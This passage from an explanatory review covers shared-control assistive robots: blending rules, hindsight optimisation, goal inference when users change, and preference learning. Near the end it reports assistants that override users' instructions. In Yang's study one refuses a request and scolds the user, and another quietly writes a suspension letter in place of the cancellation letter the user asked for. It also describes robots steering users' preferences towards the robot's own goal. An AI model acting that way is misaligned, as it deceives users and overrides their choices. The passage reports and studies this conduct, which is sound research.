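So far, the cup-and-bottle arm has either followed a push or overridden it, but a shared-control arm usually moves the hand partly as the user directs and partly towards the object it predicts the user wants. It recalculates the mixture many times a second.

Users need this help because the controls are much simpler than the robot. A user may have to steer an arm with six or seven joints using a two-axis joystick. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, gave participants two joysticks, one to move the robot's hand horizontally and one to set its height, plus a button to close the hand. Other devices read electrical signals from the user's muscles or brain. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control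 Applications*, warn that these signals are noisy and vary a lot between people and within one person.

On each pass through its control loop, the robot does four things:

1. It reads the user's input and works out what motion that input would produce under direct control.
2. It updates its belief over the goal set, using the human model.
3. It calculates a motion that would help, given that belief.
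4. It combines the help with the user's input and moves.

The user sees where the hand went and adjusts. A wheelchair can run the same loop with doorways and tables as its goals. The rule in the last step largely determines how much harm a wrong guess does.

### Blending

The simplest rule is a weighted average:

motion = (1 − w) × user's input + w × robot's motion towards the predicted goal

*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) shows that many earlier designs fit this formula. For example, a robot that takes over to finish a grasp once the hand is close to an object switches w from 0 to 1. The paper proposes that w should grow with the robot's confidence in its prediction. One of its measures of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*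 (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) adds that w should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user.

Suppose the user wants the cup and pushes fully left, while the robot is heading right for the bottle at the same speed.

| w | What the arm does | Push needed to hold it still (full push = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Moves left at 40% speed | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | Stays still | 1 |
| 0.7 | Moves right at 40% speed | 2.3 |
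| 0.9 | Moves right at 80% speed | 9 |

To override the robot, the user has to push harder than w / (1 − w) times the robot's speed. Since a joystick can't go past a full push, this user can't override the robot whenever w is above 0.5. At w = 1, the input has no effect. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy*, make the same criticism of vehicles that take over completely for certain tasks, since a passenger may want to change destination on the way.

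Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a blended arm can't get permanently stuck, apart from contrived cases such as a robot that always opposes the user with exactly matching force. This doesn't guarantee that the user can reach their goal. At w = 0.7, every joystick position moves the arm to the right, so the user never gets the cup even though the arm is never stuck.

Measuring confidence by distance can make a wrong guess harder to correct. Suppose D is 20 cm and w equals the confidence. When the hand is 12 cm from the bottle, w is 0.4, and a full push to the left slowly moves the hand away. At 8 cm, w is 0.6, so the hand keeps moving right despite the push, and w rises further as it gets closer. In this example, the user has to correct the robot before the hand is within 10 cm of the wrong object.

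Dragan and Srinivasa tested how assertive a robot should be by asking eight students to control a robot arm by moving their own arms, and to grasp the farther of two objects. They varied whether the robot's prediction was right, whether the object was easy to reach, and whether the robot was timid or aggressive. The timid robot increased its share of control, w, as its confidence grew, but never took full control. The aggressive robot took full control as soon as its confidence passed a threshold.

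Tasks took about 28 seconds on average, and a wrong prediction added 30 seconds compared with a right one. The timid version was significantly faster when the prediction was wrong, but every participant was faster with the aggressive version when the prediction was right and the object was hard to reach. The researchers calculate that the aggressive version saves time overall only if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time.

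When the robot predicted the wrong object, participants could usually correct it by moving sharply against the prediction, which lowered the robot's confidence. The robot predicted the goal from the position of the participant's own arm, which it could not move towards the wrong object. A joystick user may lack this advantage.

### Hindsight optimisation

Blending bets on a single predicted goal, so it offers little help until one goal stands out. Javdani and colleagues instead consider every goal at once. For each one, the robot calculates the cost of taking an action now and then finishing the task in the best way, where cost might be the time the task takes. It averages these costs, weighted by its belief, and chooses the action with the lowest average:

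expected cost of an action = sum over goals of (belief in the goal × cost of the action for that goal)

The name comes from a simplifying assumption that the robot will learn the true goal right after the current step. This makes the calculation fast enough to run while the user is steering, but it also means the robot never asks a question or moves just to gather information. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user is continuously supplying input and would probably find constant questions frustrating.

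Suppose the cup and the bottle are both 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right, and the robot assigns them equal probability of being the user's target. Moving 1 cm forward brings the hand about 0.8 cm closer to both. Moving 1 cm sideways brings it about 0.6 cm closer to one and takes it about 0.6 cm further from the other, so the two effects cancel out. The robot therefore helps by moving forward, even without favoring either object, whereas a blending robot with zero confidence would leave all the movement to the user.

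The robot also pays a penalty for departing from the user's command, equal to the square of the difference. A simplified version shows what this does to a wrong belief. Suppose the objects are directly left and right of the hand, motion to the right is positive, and each unit of movement towards the true goal saves a cost of k. The action with the lowest expected cost is then

motion = user's input + (k / 2) × (belief in the bottle − belief in the cup)

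The user's input now counts in full, however confident the robot is, and the robot adds its own push of at most k/2. At k = 1, a robot that is 99% sure of the bottle adds 0.49 to the right, so a user who pushes fully left still moves the arm left at about half speed. At k = 3, it adds 1.47, and the arm moves right despite the user's full push left. In this simple case, keeping k below 2 guarantees that the arm moves in the direction of a full push, without capping the robot's confidence. If the user lets go of the joystick, though, the arm moves toward the bottle by itself.

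Ten people with experience in robotics used hindsight optimisation and a version of blending to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input with hindsight optimisation, and they noticed that it was faster. But when asked how much they would like to use each system, they gave blending an average of 4.9 out of 7 and hindsight optimisation 4.1. They also leaned towards blending when asked to choose between the two, though neither difference was statistically significant.

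Participants felt more in control with blending than with hindsight optimisation. One complained that hindsight optimisation seemed to have "a mind of its own", despite being a little faster with it after some practice. The recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some participants who liked hindsight optimisation let the robot do most of the task and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, whose strategy seems to have differed from theirs.

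The study doesn't isolate the effect of considering all the goals, because the hindsight robot helped from the starting position, while the blending robot gave no help until the hand was close to an object. A blending robot that started earlier might have narrowed the gap in speed, and perhaps users would have liked it less.

### Minimal deviation

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from the user's action and change it only if it is bad enough. The robot gives each available action a value, measured from the value of the worst one. It then discards every action that falls below a threshold:

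threshold = (1 − tolerance) × value of the best action

The robot takes the remaining action most similar to the user's. A tolerance of 1 allows every action, so the user has full control, while a tolerance of 0 allows only the best action, so the user's input matters only when actions tie for best.

Suppose the robot has inferred with certainty that the user wants the bottle. It assigns a value of 10 to moving right, 6 to moving forward and 0 to moving left, but the user pushes left for the cup. With a tolerance of 0.5, the threshold is 5, so the arm moves forward, the permitted action closest to left. With a tolerance of 0.2, the threshold is 8, so the arm moves right. At either tolerance, pushing harder makes no difference, and the arm moves left only if the robot changes its values. The robot permits the action it rates worst only at a tolerance of exactly 1.

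| Rule | What a confident wrong belief does | What the user must do to prevail |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | Shrinks the user's share of the motion, possibly to nothing | Outpush the robot, or lower its confidence |
| Hindsight optimisation | Adds a push towards the wrong goal | Push harder than the robot's addition |
| Minimal deviation | Blocks the actions the user wants | Give input that changes the robot's values |

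In most of their experiments, Reddy and colleagues used a robot with no list of goals or explicit belief about the user's goal. A neural network estimated the value of each action from the situation and the user's current input. It learned from a reward that included a signal for success or failure at the end of each attempt. By trial and error, it could learn, for instance, that a press to the left meant the landing site was on the left. The network used only the latest input because versions with a memory worked less well. A user's earlier slip therefore couldn't leave the robot with a wrong belief about the goal, but if the network had learned to misinterpret the controls, it would keep doing so until it was trained further.

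The researchers first tested it with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, where the robot couldn't see the landing site. One pilot was slow to change actions, one chose wrong actions at random, and one only signalled the direction of the site and ignored gravity.

| Simulated pilot | Successful landings, alone → assisted | Crashes, alone → assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15% → 29% | 75% → 19% |
| Random errors | 15% → 24% | 70% → 16% |
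| Signals direction only | 0% → 6% | 100% → 65% |

The researchers also swapped the pilots after training. A robot trained with the signalling pilot landed successfully with that pilot 46% of the time, while robots trained with the other two pilots landed successfully with it 0% and 10% of the time. Although the network had no explicit model of the user, training had still fitted it to a particular kind of user. When the researchers had an approximately correct model of the slow pilot, a robot that used it to infer the goal did better than one that learned from raw input.

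In a test with 12 people, the tolerance was 0.6 while participants were pressing a key and 0 when they weren't. Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the robot's help than without it. Participants and robot together also landed more often than the robot alone, but they crashed more often too. Participants found the help useful for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and they felt it steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

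Four people then flew a real quadrotor drone, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing an object that only they knew. This time the tolerance was 1 whenever they pressed a key, so the drone did exactly what they asked. The rest of the time, it flew itself. Participants tended to turn the camera first, then leave the flying to the robot. A wrong guess could still move the drone while they were idle, but pressing a key overrode it.

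### How the robot interprets a correction

When an arm heads for the wrong object, the user pushes back, and the robot has to interpret that push too. Its inference can also go wrong before the user does anything. A robot that infers the goal from the path of its hand may start out slightly in favour of a bottle on the right, move the hand that way, and then count its own movement as evidence for the bottle. To avoid this, Javdani and colleagues calculated the robot's belief about the goal only from the user's control inputs.

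That removes the robot's own motion from the evidence, but it doesn't correct errors in the robot's model of the user. The study's model assumes that users steer as though the robot weren't helping. Suppose someone wants the bottle and pushes right three times, which at β = 1 raises the robot's belief that they want the bottle to 0.95. The robot starts helping and the arm moves too fast, so the user pushes left twice to slow it down. The belief falls to 0.73, even though the user still wants the bottle. If the user has the joystick's directions backwards, the error grows with each correction.

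Fast control loops can also make the robot overconfident. Javdani and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the inputs so far, which treats every joystick reading as a separate choice. Suppose a robot takes 50 readings a second and assumes a β of only 0.1 for each. If a hand spasm holds the joystick to the left for one second, the odds in favour of the cup rise to exp(5), or 148 to 1. The user then has to push right for a full second to bring the odds back to even. If the designer had chosen β = 1 to suit single deliberate pushes but applied it to every reading, the same spasm would produce odds of exp(50).

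A robot's help also changes how people steer it. Dragan and Srinivasa found that their software identified the right object less often when the assistance was aggressive, because participants moved less precisely. Some participants also moved one joint at a time, which made the task simpler for them but didn't fit a model based on short, direct paths. The software did much better when it used the movement's starting point than when it picked the nearest object. The researchers attributed some of its remaining mistakes in rearranged scenes to a wrong model of how people steer.

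### What a wrong guess does to speed and satisfaction

A wrong guess is less of a problem when the robot isn't moving the same hand as the user. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the virtual partner had its own figure, so it could choose a bad task but never pull the participant off course. The predictive version of the partner was given the true goal immediately for half of the 196 participants and had to infer it for the other half.

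The partner that inferred the goal was wrong about it 27% of the time on average. Participants still finished 0.47 seconds sooner with it than with the reactive partner, which replanned only after they had reached a task, and rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale. With the partner that knew the goal, they finished 0.69 seconds sooner than with the reactive one and rated it 1.44 points higher. Perfect inference would therefore have helped, but imperfect inference produced most of the gain in speed.

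This looks much looser than the 16% limit for aggressive blending. One figure is a percentage of moments and the other a percentage of whole tasks, but the difference makes sense because Liu and colleagues' robot partner could change its plan as soon as its guess changed, while a participant with an aggressive arm had to regain control first.

People's preferences between systems depend on control as well as speed. In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, participants mostly preferred whichever version was faster, but on easy tasks some chose the timid one because they felt more in control, though it was slightly slower. Others followed the aggressive robot's motion without realising that they weren't in charge, and losing control didn't matter to them because the robot's plan matched their own so well. Several participants wanted to be able to tell that the robot was doing the right thing, which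 is a reason to display its belief.

The people who most need an assistive arm may weigh these things differently. Both papers cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred to control an assistive robot manually for tasks such as grasping, and were not noticeably faster in its autonomous mode. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* project let people with and without spinal cord injuries use spoken instructions to change how control was shared. This seems sensible, since someone who tires easily may want more help in the evening than in the morning. Farhadi and colleagues also favour systems that adapt to the individual, and warn that frequent, unexplained overrides frustrate users and erode their trust.

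The samples seriously limit this evidence. Dragan and Srinivasa tested eight students, and Javdani and colleagues tested ten people who already knew about robots. A student who dislikes the robot's help can pick up the cup by hand. Someone who can't may tolerate a robot that takes a lot of control because it gets the job done, or may object more strongly because the robot is their only way of reaching the cup.

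### Helping without guessing the goal

A robot can also help without deciding what the user wants. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose a robot that increases the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions influence what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the user's choice of action could carry about the situation that follows.

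Suppose a tray blocks the hand on both sides, so that pushing left and pushing right leave it in the same place. The user has 0 bits of empowerment over where the hand goes. If the robot moves the tray, the two pushes lead to different places and the user has 1 bit. If the joystick then misreads 27% of pushes, the user has only 0.16 bits, so filtering out the errors would also help. The robot could help in either way without knowing whether the user wanted the cup or the bottle. Because it doesn't use a list of possible goals, it couldn't be misled by the user's goal being missing from one.

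Du and colleagues compared the idea with goal inference and tested it in a user study on a simulated control task. Because empowerment is hard to calculate when a robot can move continuously, they used a simpler stand-in. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) developed a way to estimate empowerment in more complex settings and applied it to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game.

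The method still needs a list of actions the user can take, and it assumes the user knows what those actions do. If the list includes joystick movements that are too difficult for this user, the robot may create options they can't reach. Someone who has the joystick backwards still has 1 bit of empowerment, because each push reliably leads to a different place, but they will keep ending up in the wrong one.

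The designer also has to decide how far ahead the robot should look and which differences between outcomes matter. A robot that counts every hand position as a separate outcome might keep the arm free to move in all directions when the user just wants it to hold a cup steady. People also sometimes want fewer options. A user who asks the robot to lock away the pill bottle gives up some influence over what happens next, so a robot that only maximised empowerment would have a reason to leave the cupboard open.

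## What happens when the user changes and the model does not?

In the examples so far, the user of the cup-and-bottle arm has wanted one object and handled the joystick in one way from start to finish. But real users change. They may switch goals partway through a task, get better at the controls, adjust to the way the robot moves, or find out what they like only by trying things.

These changes can look the same to the robot. Suppose a user pushes left six times and then starts pushing right. They may have wanted the cup and then decided on the pill bottle, they may have wanted the bottle all along and just realised that they had the joystick backwards, or they may have sipped the drink and disliked it. The robot should now fetch the bottle in every case, but what it should expect tomorrow depends on why the user switched. A user who disliked the drink will probably refuse it again, while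 a user who had the joystick backwards will push differently for every object from now on.

### When the goal changes during a task

A robot that assumes a fixed goal gives old pushes as much weight as new ones. With β = 1 and an even prior, 20 pushes to the right make the odds in favour of the bottle e^20 to 1, or about 485 million to 1. If the user then wants the cup, each push to the left divides those odds by e, so the odds are even after 20 pushes and the robot favours the cup only after the 21st.

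The usual repair is to let the goal change. Before each push, the robot shifts a little of its belief from each goal to the other. If it allows a 5% chance of a change at each step:

belief in the bottle before the push = 0.95 × old belief in the bottle + 0.05 × old belief in the cup

It then applies Bayes' rule as usual. Its belief in the bottle now levels off near 0.97, however often the user pushes right, because the allowance for change removes as much confidence as each new push adds. When the user starts pushing left, the belief falls to 0.82, then 0.57, and the third push takes it below one half, to 0.32.

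The drawback is more false alarms. A user with β = 1 who still wants the bottle pushes the wrong way 27% of the time, and any given three consecutive pushes will all go the wrong way about 2% of the time. The table shows the trade-off after 20 pushes to the right.

| Chance of a change at each step | Belief in the bottle | Pushes to the left before the robot favours the cup | Chance that the next pushes are all slips |
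|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost 1 | 21 | About one in a trillion |
| 1% | 0.994 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.97 | 3 | 2% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 1 | 27% |

The trade-off is easier when the user makes fewer mistakes. At β = 5 and a 5% chance of change, a single push to the left is enough, and the user pushes left by mistake only 0.7% of the time. The designer also has to decide what counts as a step. A 5% chance means one change every 20 steps on average, which may be reasonable if each step is a deliberate push. If each step is a joystick reading and the arm takes 50 readings a second, it would mean a new goal every 0.4 seconds.

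Allowing for change also makes it harder for the robot to ignore a stop order. In the earlier example, a user with the joystick backwards pushed left six times and pressed stop, and the robot was still 99.3% sure about the cup. If the robot assumes a 5% chance of change at each step, it is only 81% sure after the stop, below the 99% it needed to carry on.

False alarms also occur in robots that watch a person's whole body. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a robot that works beside a person and tries to detect when they want to cooperate. Someone who is just walking past the robot's hand can look as though they want to take hold of it. The system therefore waits for physical contact before it lets the person guide the arm, which makes a false alarm fairly harmless. An arm choosing between a cup and a bottle could likewise slow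 down when it detects a possible new goal, and change course only after another push.

### Detecting a switch from the steps of a plan

Longer tasks give a robot more to go on, because some actions make no sense under the old goal. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, use this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns at the steps of a recipe. The robot has a list of goals and a bank of step sequences that would achieve each one. It decides whether the goal has changed as follows:

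1. It keeps up to three candidate sets of the person's past actions that could all belong to one recipe.
2. It adds each new action to every set and checks whether any recipe in the bank still fits.
3. If none fits, it concludes that the person has switched.
4. It then looks for older actions that fit with the new one, dropping those that few recipes share and keeping common ones such as chopping fruit.

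The robot also tries to make the new goal easier to infer. It does the steps that many of the remaining recipes share and leaves the person the steps that only a few recipes need, so the person's next action is more informative.

Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 possible switches between 30 recipes, with three kinds of cook. One never changed goal, one switched once and made no mistakes, and one switched once and made a mistake at 10% of steps. Their main comparison was with a Bayesian filter by Jain and Argall, which allows the goal to change at each step, as in the calculation above. They also ran two methods that assume a fixed goal but choose actions to reveal it.

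When the cook kept one goal, the new method and the filter both stopped making wrong guesses at about the midpoint of the task. When the cook switched goals, the new method identified the new recipe sooner and guessed correctly more often, even if the cook made mistakes. The fixed-goal methods often missed the switch. In a demonstration on a real robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and then put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. The new method soon recognised a fruit parfait, while the filter had trouble identifying it until the last step.

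These results favour explicit detection, but they don't show how much it contributes, because the new method does more than declare a switch. It also keeps a longer record of the person's actions than the filter does and steers the person towards informative ones. The physical test had only one participant, who knew how the method worked. The method also needs a complete list of goals, doesn't allow anyone to repeat an action or wait, and takes 2 to 5 seconds to choose each robot action.

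The detector would be little use for a joystick, because a push to the left never rules out the bottle if the user sometimes slips. Adding yogurt to a glass, by contrast, does rule out a smoothie. An assistive arm could therefore use the filter for individual pushes and the detector for the steps of a meal. It could also track how well any goal explains the user's recent behaviour, and rely less on its inference when none explains it well.

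### When the user gets better at the controls

Practice makes a user more reliable, and a robot that keeps its old β will underestimate how reliable they are. It will then override correct pushes, as the robot in the nine-in-ten example did when it assumed β = 1 for a user with β = 5.

Early mistakes can also mislead the robot after the user has corrected them. Suppose a user who wants the bottle pushes left six times before realising that the joystick works the other way round. A robot that assumes a fixed goal needs seven correct pushes before it favours the bottle. A robot that allows a 5% chance of the goal changing needs only three, but it wrongly concludes that the user first wanted the cup. If it stores that conclusion, it will record the user's confusion about the joystick as a preference for the cup. A permanent bias in the user's input would need a different fix.

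Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model how a user learns about a robot. They represent the user's current idea of the robot, such as how much it lags, as a set of numbers that changes with each movement the user sees. They train a neural network on recordings of people practising to predict how the numbers change. Because they can't observe the numbers directly, they fit the network so that each recorded command is close to the best one given what the user believed at the time.

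The robot can then plan movements that correct the user's idea faster. In the user study, people used hand gestures to steer a seven-joint arm around a diamond of four targets while software made the arm drift in one direction. Twelve people supplied the practice recordings and ten others tested the result. The teaching robot first exaggerated the drift to make the problem more obvious. Participants' own commands were significantly closer to the best ones when they practised with the teaching robot than without it.

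However, participants' ratings of how easily they controlled the arm and how well they understood it showed no significant difference. Tian and colleagues suggest that the attempts, at about a minute each, were too short for participants to notice one. The study measured commands while the robot was still teaching, so it doesn't show that participants kept the skill afterwards. All of the participants had technical backgrounds. The single model of learning was averaged over the people who supplied the recordings, so it may fit a user with a tremor badly.

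### When the user is still finding out what they like

When users haven't tried every option, their requests are a poor guide to what they would like best. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a version of a standard problem in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide their plays between trying new machines and using the one that looks best. In the assistive version, the person asks for a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and only the person sees the payout. For example, the person could ask for one of several unfamiliar drinks, and the robot would choose which to serve, but only the person would taste it.

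A robot can easily help someone who already knows what they like by serving whatever they have asked for most often. The person's mistakes soon stop mattering. Suppose there are two drinks, one worth 1 and the other 0, and the person asks for the better one 73% of the time. The paper's formula then gives an average total loss of less than 9, however many drinks the robot serves.

The same robot can fail someone who is still learning. Suppose tea is always worth 0.5 to a person, and a new juice is worth 1 when they enjoy it, which is 80% of the time, and 0 otherwise. They try the juice once and don't enjoy it. The juice's average so far is 0, so they ask for tea from then on. The robot sees repeated requests for tea and serves it forever, and the person gets 0.3 less per drink on average than they would from juice. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of trap can keep the average loss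 per round from shrinking to zero.

The main positive theorem requires only that the person asks most often for whatever has the best average so far. A robot can then bring the average loss per round to zero in the long run. It serves every option again and again, but less and less often, and otherwise serves the person's most frequent request. The occasional glass of juice corrects the person's unlucky first impression, and they start to ask for juice.

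Someone who learns badly alone can be the easiest to help. For example, a person might ask for the same drink again after a good one and a different one after a bad one. A person who does this alone never settles on the best drink. But the robot can infer from each request whether the last drink was good, so it can use the best known strategy for the gambling problem as if it had tasted the drinks itself.

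Chan and colleagues also prove a limit on any robot. To choose wrongly at most a fraction f of the time among N options, it needs requests that carry at least this much information about the best option:

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

For four options and a 10% error rate, that is 0.8 bits. In simulations with 12 versions of the learning strategies, the versions whose early requests carried more information tended to lose less reward with help (correlation of −0.82).

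The simulations used four options, each giving a reward of 0 or 1, over 50 rounds. The researchers trained a neural network to help each kind of learner, then tested what happened when its model of the learner was wrong. The table shows how much the robot's help added to the total reward.

| How the simulated user chooses | Robot has the correct model | Robot assumes the user already knows what they like |
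|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a good result, switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Leans towards options that might turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| A near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Help based on the wrong assumption was worse than no help for four of the five learners. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse even with the correct model, which the researchers attribute to imperfect training of the robot. Modeling the user as a learner wasn't always enough either. A robot trained for any other strategy made things worse for the learner in the top row, although a robot trained for that learner helped the next three.

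In another version, the robot could either choose an option itself or let the user choose. It learned to serve a variety of options first, then to let the user choose while it watched, and finally to serve the user's favourite. A robot trained with users who already knew their preferences skipped the first stage. All the users were simulated, and their situation never changed from one round to the next, so the figures show how much a wrong model of learning could matter but don't measure its effect with real people.

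### What a learner's choices reveal

Some of the limits hold even if the robot only watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the robot knows only that the learner's average loss shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best but not how much better it is than the others. For the same reason, the rational user who always took the drink never revealed how much it was worth.

The robot can do better if the learner is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and their estimates approach the truth quickly enough. It can then work backwards from how often they choose each action:

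reward of A − reward of B = (1 / β) × ln(number of times A / number of times B)

Suppose the cup is worth 1 more than the bottle and β = 1, but the user chooses at random for the first 20 pushes. The formula gives a difference of about 0.78 after 100 pushes and 0.98 after 1,000, because the random choices become a smaller share of the record. The formula fails if either count is zero, so the robot must have seen every action at least once. The paper has no experiments, and an assistive robot may never see 1,000 comparable choices.

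In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) try to recover what the learner believes now, which may be false. They consider a learner who chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on each option's estimated value and the learner's uncertainty about it. If the observer knows the learner's starting uncertainty and how variable the rewards are, it can calculate the learner's current uncertainty from how often the learner has tried each option. It then estimates the choice probabilities and solves for the differences in estimated value between options.

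This helps an assistive robot distinguish a person who has tried the juice and dislikes it from one who has had a single bad glass. But it works only while the person is still exploring. Once they nearly always choose tea, the robot can't tell how much worse they think the juice is, because small errors in the estimated choice probability have a large effect on the inferred difference. In one version of the method, with two options and equal uncertainty of 1 about each, mistaking a 50% choice probability for 51% changes the inferred difference by 0.05, while mistaking 98% for 99% changes it by 0.55.

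In simulations, Petriconi and colleagues recovered the differences with bounded error, including for learners that followed somewhat different rules from those the method assumes. To estimate the choice probabilities from actions alone, they used batches of 500 to 2,000 choices in which the learner's beliefs stayed fixed. A person's opinions about drinks would change over that many choices, so the method needs another way to estimate the probabilities before it could help with everyday choices.

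### Can a robot that models learning steer it?

A robot that can predict how experience changes a user can also choose experiences to produce a particular change. Tian and colleagues show this in simulation. In one task, the user wants to put an object in one of three trays but hasn't noticed that only one has room. In another, the user wants to reach straight for a cup, although the robot has data showing that this grasp often fails. The researchers assume that the robot "knows best" and reward it for finishing the task its way with little intervention.

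The robot changes the user's mind without being told to. It pushes harder at the start, the user's goal or preferred path shifts towards the robot's, and the robot then has less work to do. A robot that doesn't model the user's learning eventually stops pushing and follows the user's commands, so in this case the more accurate human model gives the user less say.

Any robot that decides what a user experiences affects what they come to like, so leaving learning out of the robot's model doesn't remove that influence. In the tea example, the robot had no model of learning and still kept the user from discovering the juice.

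A better safeguard is to limit what the robot gains from influencing the user. In the gambling problem, the robot does well only if the user enjoys the results, and the robot in the main theorem never stops offering any option, so a user who prefers tea will keep getting the chance to find that out. In the simulations by Tian and colleagues, the robot judges success by its own idea of the right goal, so if it is wrong about the trays, it will persuade the user to make the same mistake. Tian and colleagues also warn that if a user has an unmodelled bias, such as short-sightedness, the network could misrepresent how the user learns, and the robot could then influence the user in ways nobody intended.

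Steering is easiest to justify when it concerns facts about the machine, such as which way the arm drifts, because the user can check them and almost certainly wants to know them. It is much harder to justify when it concerns preferences. Even in the tray example, the robot could tell the user that two of the trays are full and let the user decide whether to make room in one.

### Profiles that outlast the preference

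A software assistant that remembers its user between conversations runs into the same problem over months. Its stored profile works as a prior, which should weaken with age. Suppose a robot arm's profile puts the probability that the user prefers the pill bottle at 0.90, and the robot assumes a 5% chance each evening that the preference has reversed. After six evenings without new evidence, the probability falls to 0.71, and one push towards the cup at β = 1 makes the robot favour the cup. If the robot never lets the probability decay, it will still favour the pill bottle after the same push a year later.

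*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models update their view of a user's preferences. It contains six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users, and 4,245 multiple-choice questions. In one example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice. She mentions the new job but never says that her taste has changed. When a preference has changed, one of the four wrong answers matches the old preference.

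For all 25 models, the outdated answer made up more than 25% of errors, the share expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. The difference was statistically significant for 23 of them. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of all questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, but the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history, so the answers models usually guess would be wrong. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of two of the newest models by 11 to 22 percentage points, so those models could evidently use a new preference when it was stated explicitly.

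An assistant shouldn't discard a profile every time it gets news about the user either. Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks and asked them to rate their preferences before and after events the participants had planned. Only 17.5% of the 470 events analysed produced a large change, defined as two to five of six related ratings moving by at least three points on a seven-point scale. A designer needs this kind of figure to set the probability that a user's preferences change, but this one is a rate per life event, not per evening or joystick push.

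*UserToolBench* (2026) includes a smaller test in which models had to choose and use software tools according to the user's latest preference. On average, GPT-5.4 got the whole sequence of actions right 30% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38% and GLM-5 49%. The test used only ten profiles, and its designers describe it as a check that their method can represent changing preferences. Models may also have failed some sequences because they had trouble using the tools.

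*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tests what happens when a profile conflicts with a direct request, which neither of the previous tests measures. Yang uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for an assistant letting its picture of a user override their present instruction without permission. Yang first collected 118 public reports of problems with AI systems, not all of them overrides. In one, a user asked for one last image prompt, and the assistant listed their earlier "final" attempts, accused them of procrastinating and refused. Because selected complaints can't show how common this is, Yang then gave six models controlled conversation histories followed by a conflicting instruction. The models generally kept positions from the earlier conversation, but some openly resisted the instruction while others changed the document they produced.

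An experiment with 360 participants compared these responses. When the assistant wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead of a cancellation, 75.0% of participants sent it. Many of them may have come to want a suspension, but 11 sent the letter even though they reported that they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer participants sent a letter, but the letters they sent matched their instructions. This is a reason for an assistant that doubts an order to object openly rather than quietly do something else, because a user who can see the objection can still insist.

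## How can a robot notice that its model does not explain the user?

Bayes' rule only compares the goals in the goal set with one another, so it can make a robot confident in the best of several bad explanations. To notice that they are all bad, the robot also has to measure how well the best one fits. The rationality level β can serve as this measure. If a user looks irrational under every goal the robot considers, they may be acting rationally towards a goal the robot doesn't know about.

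The robot therefore estimates β along with the goal, and treats a low estimate as a sign that its model may be wrong. Suppose the user of the cup-and-bottle arm can push forward as well as left and right, and only a push towards the goal is worth 1. The user wants a jar that is ahead and slightly to the left, but the jar isn't in the goal set. They push forward four times and left twice.

A robot that fixes β at 5 learns nothing from the forward pushes, which are equally unlikely under both goals. The two pushes to the left then make the robot almost certain that the user wants the cup. Another robot starts by treating β = 0, 1 and 5 as equally likely.

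| User's pushes | Belief in the cup, β fixed at 5 | Belief in the cup, β estimated | Most likely β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six left | Almost 1 | 0.998 | 5 (probability 0.96) |
| Four forward, two left | 0.99995 | 0.58 | 0 (probability 0.78) |

Estimating β makes this robot's inference almost no worse when the user wants the cup. When the user wants the jar, estimating β keeps the robot from becoming confident in the wrong object, although the robot still doesn't identify the right one.

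### Estimating β from demonstrations

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a robot that learns from demonstrated paths. The researchers call the estimate of β the robot's "situational confidence". The reward parameter θ is a list of weights on features of the path, such as its distance from a laptop, and the weighted sum of these features is the path's cost. The robot assumes a Boltzmann-rational user, who favours low-cost paths. Since doubling θ has the same effect as doubling β, the researchers fix the overall size of θ. The robot applies Bayes' rule to every combination of θ and β on a grid. It can't add up the probabilities of all possible paths, so it uses 1,500 sample paths, each planned for a random θ. The researchers say this shortcut works well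 in practice but has no theoretical justification.

If the most likely β is low for every θ, the robot can stop and ask the user what they meant. It can also carry on with its updated belief about θ, which will have changed little because a low β gives the demonstration little weight.

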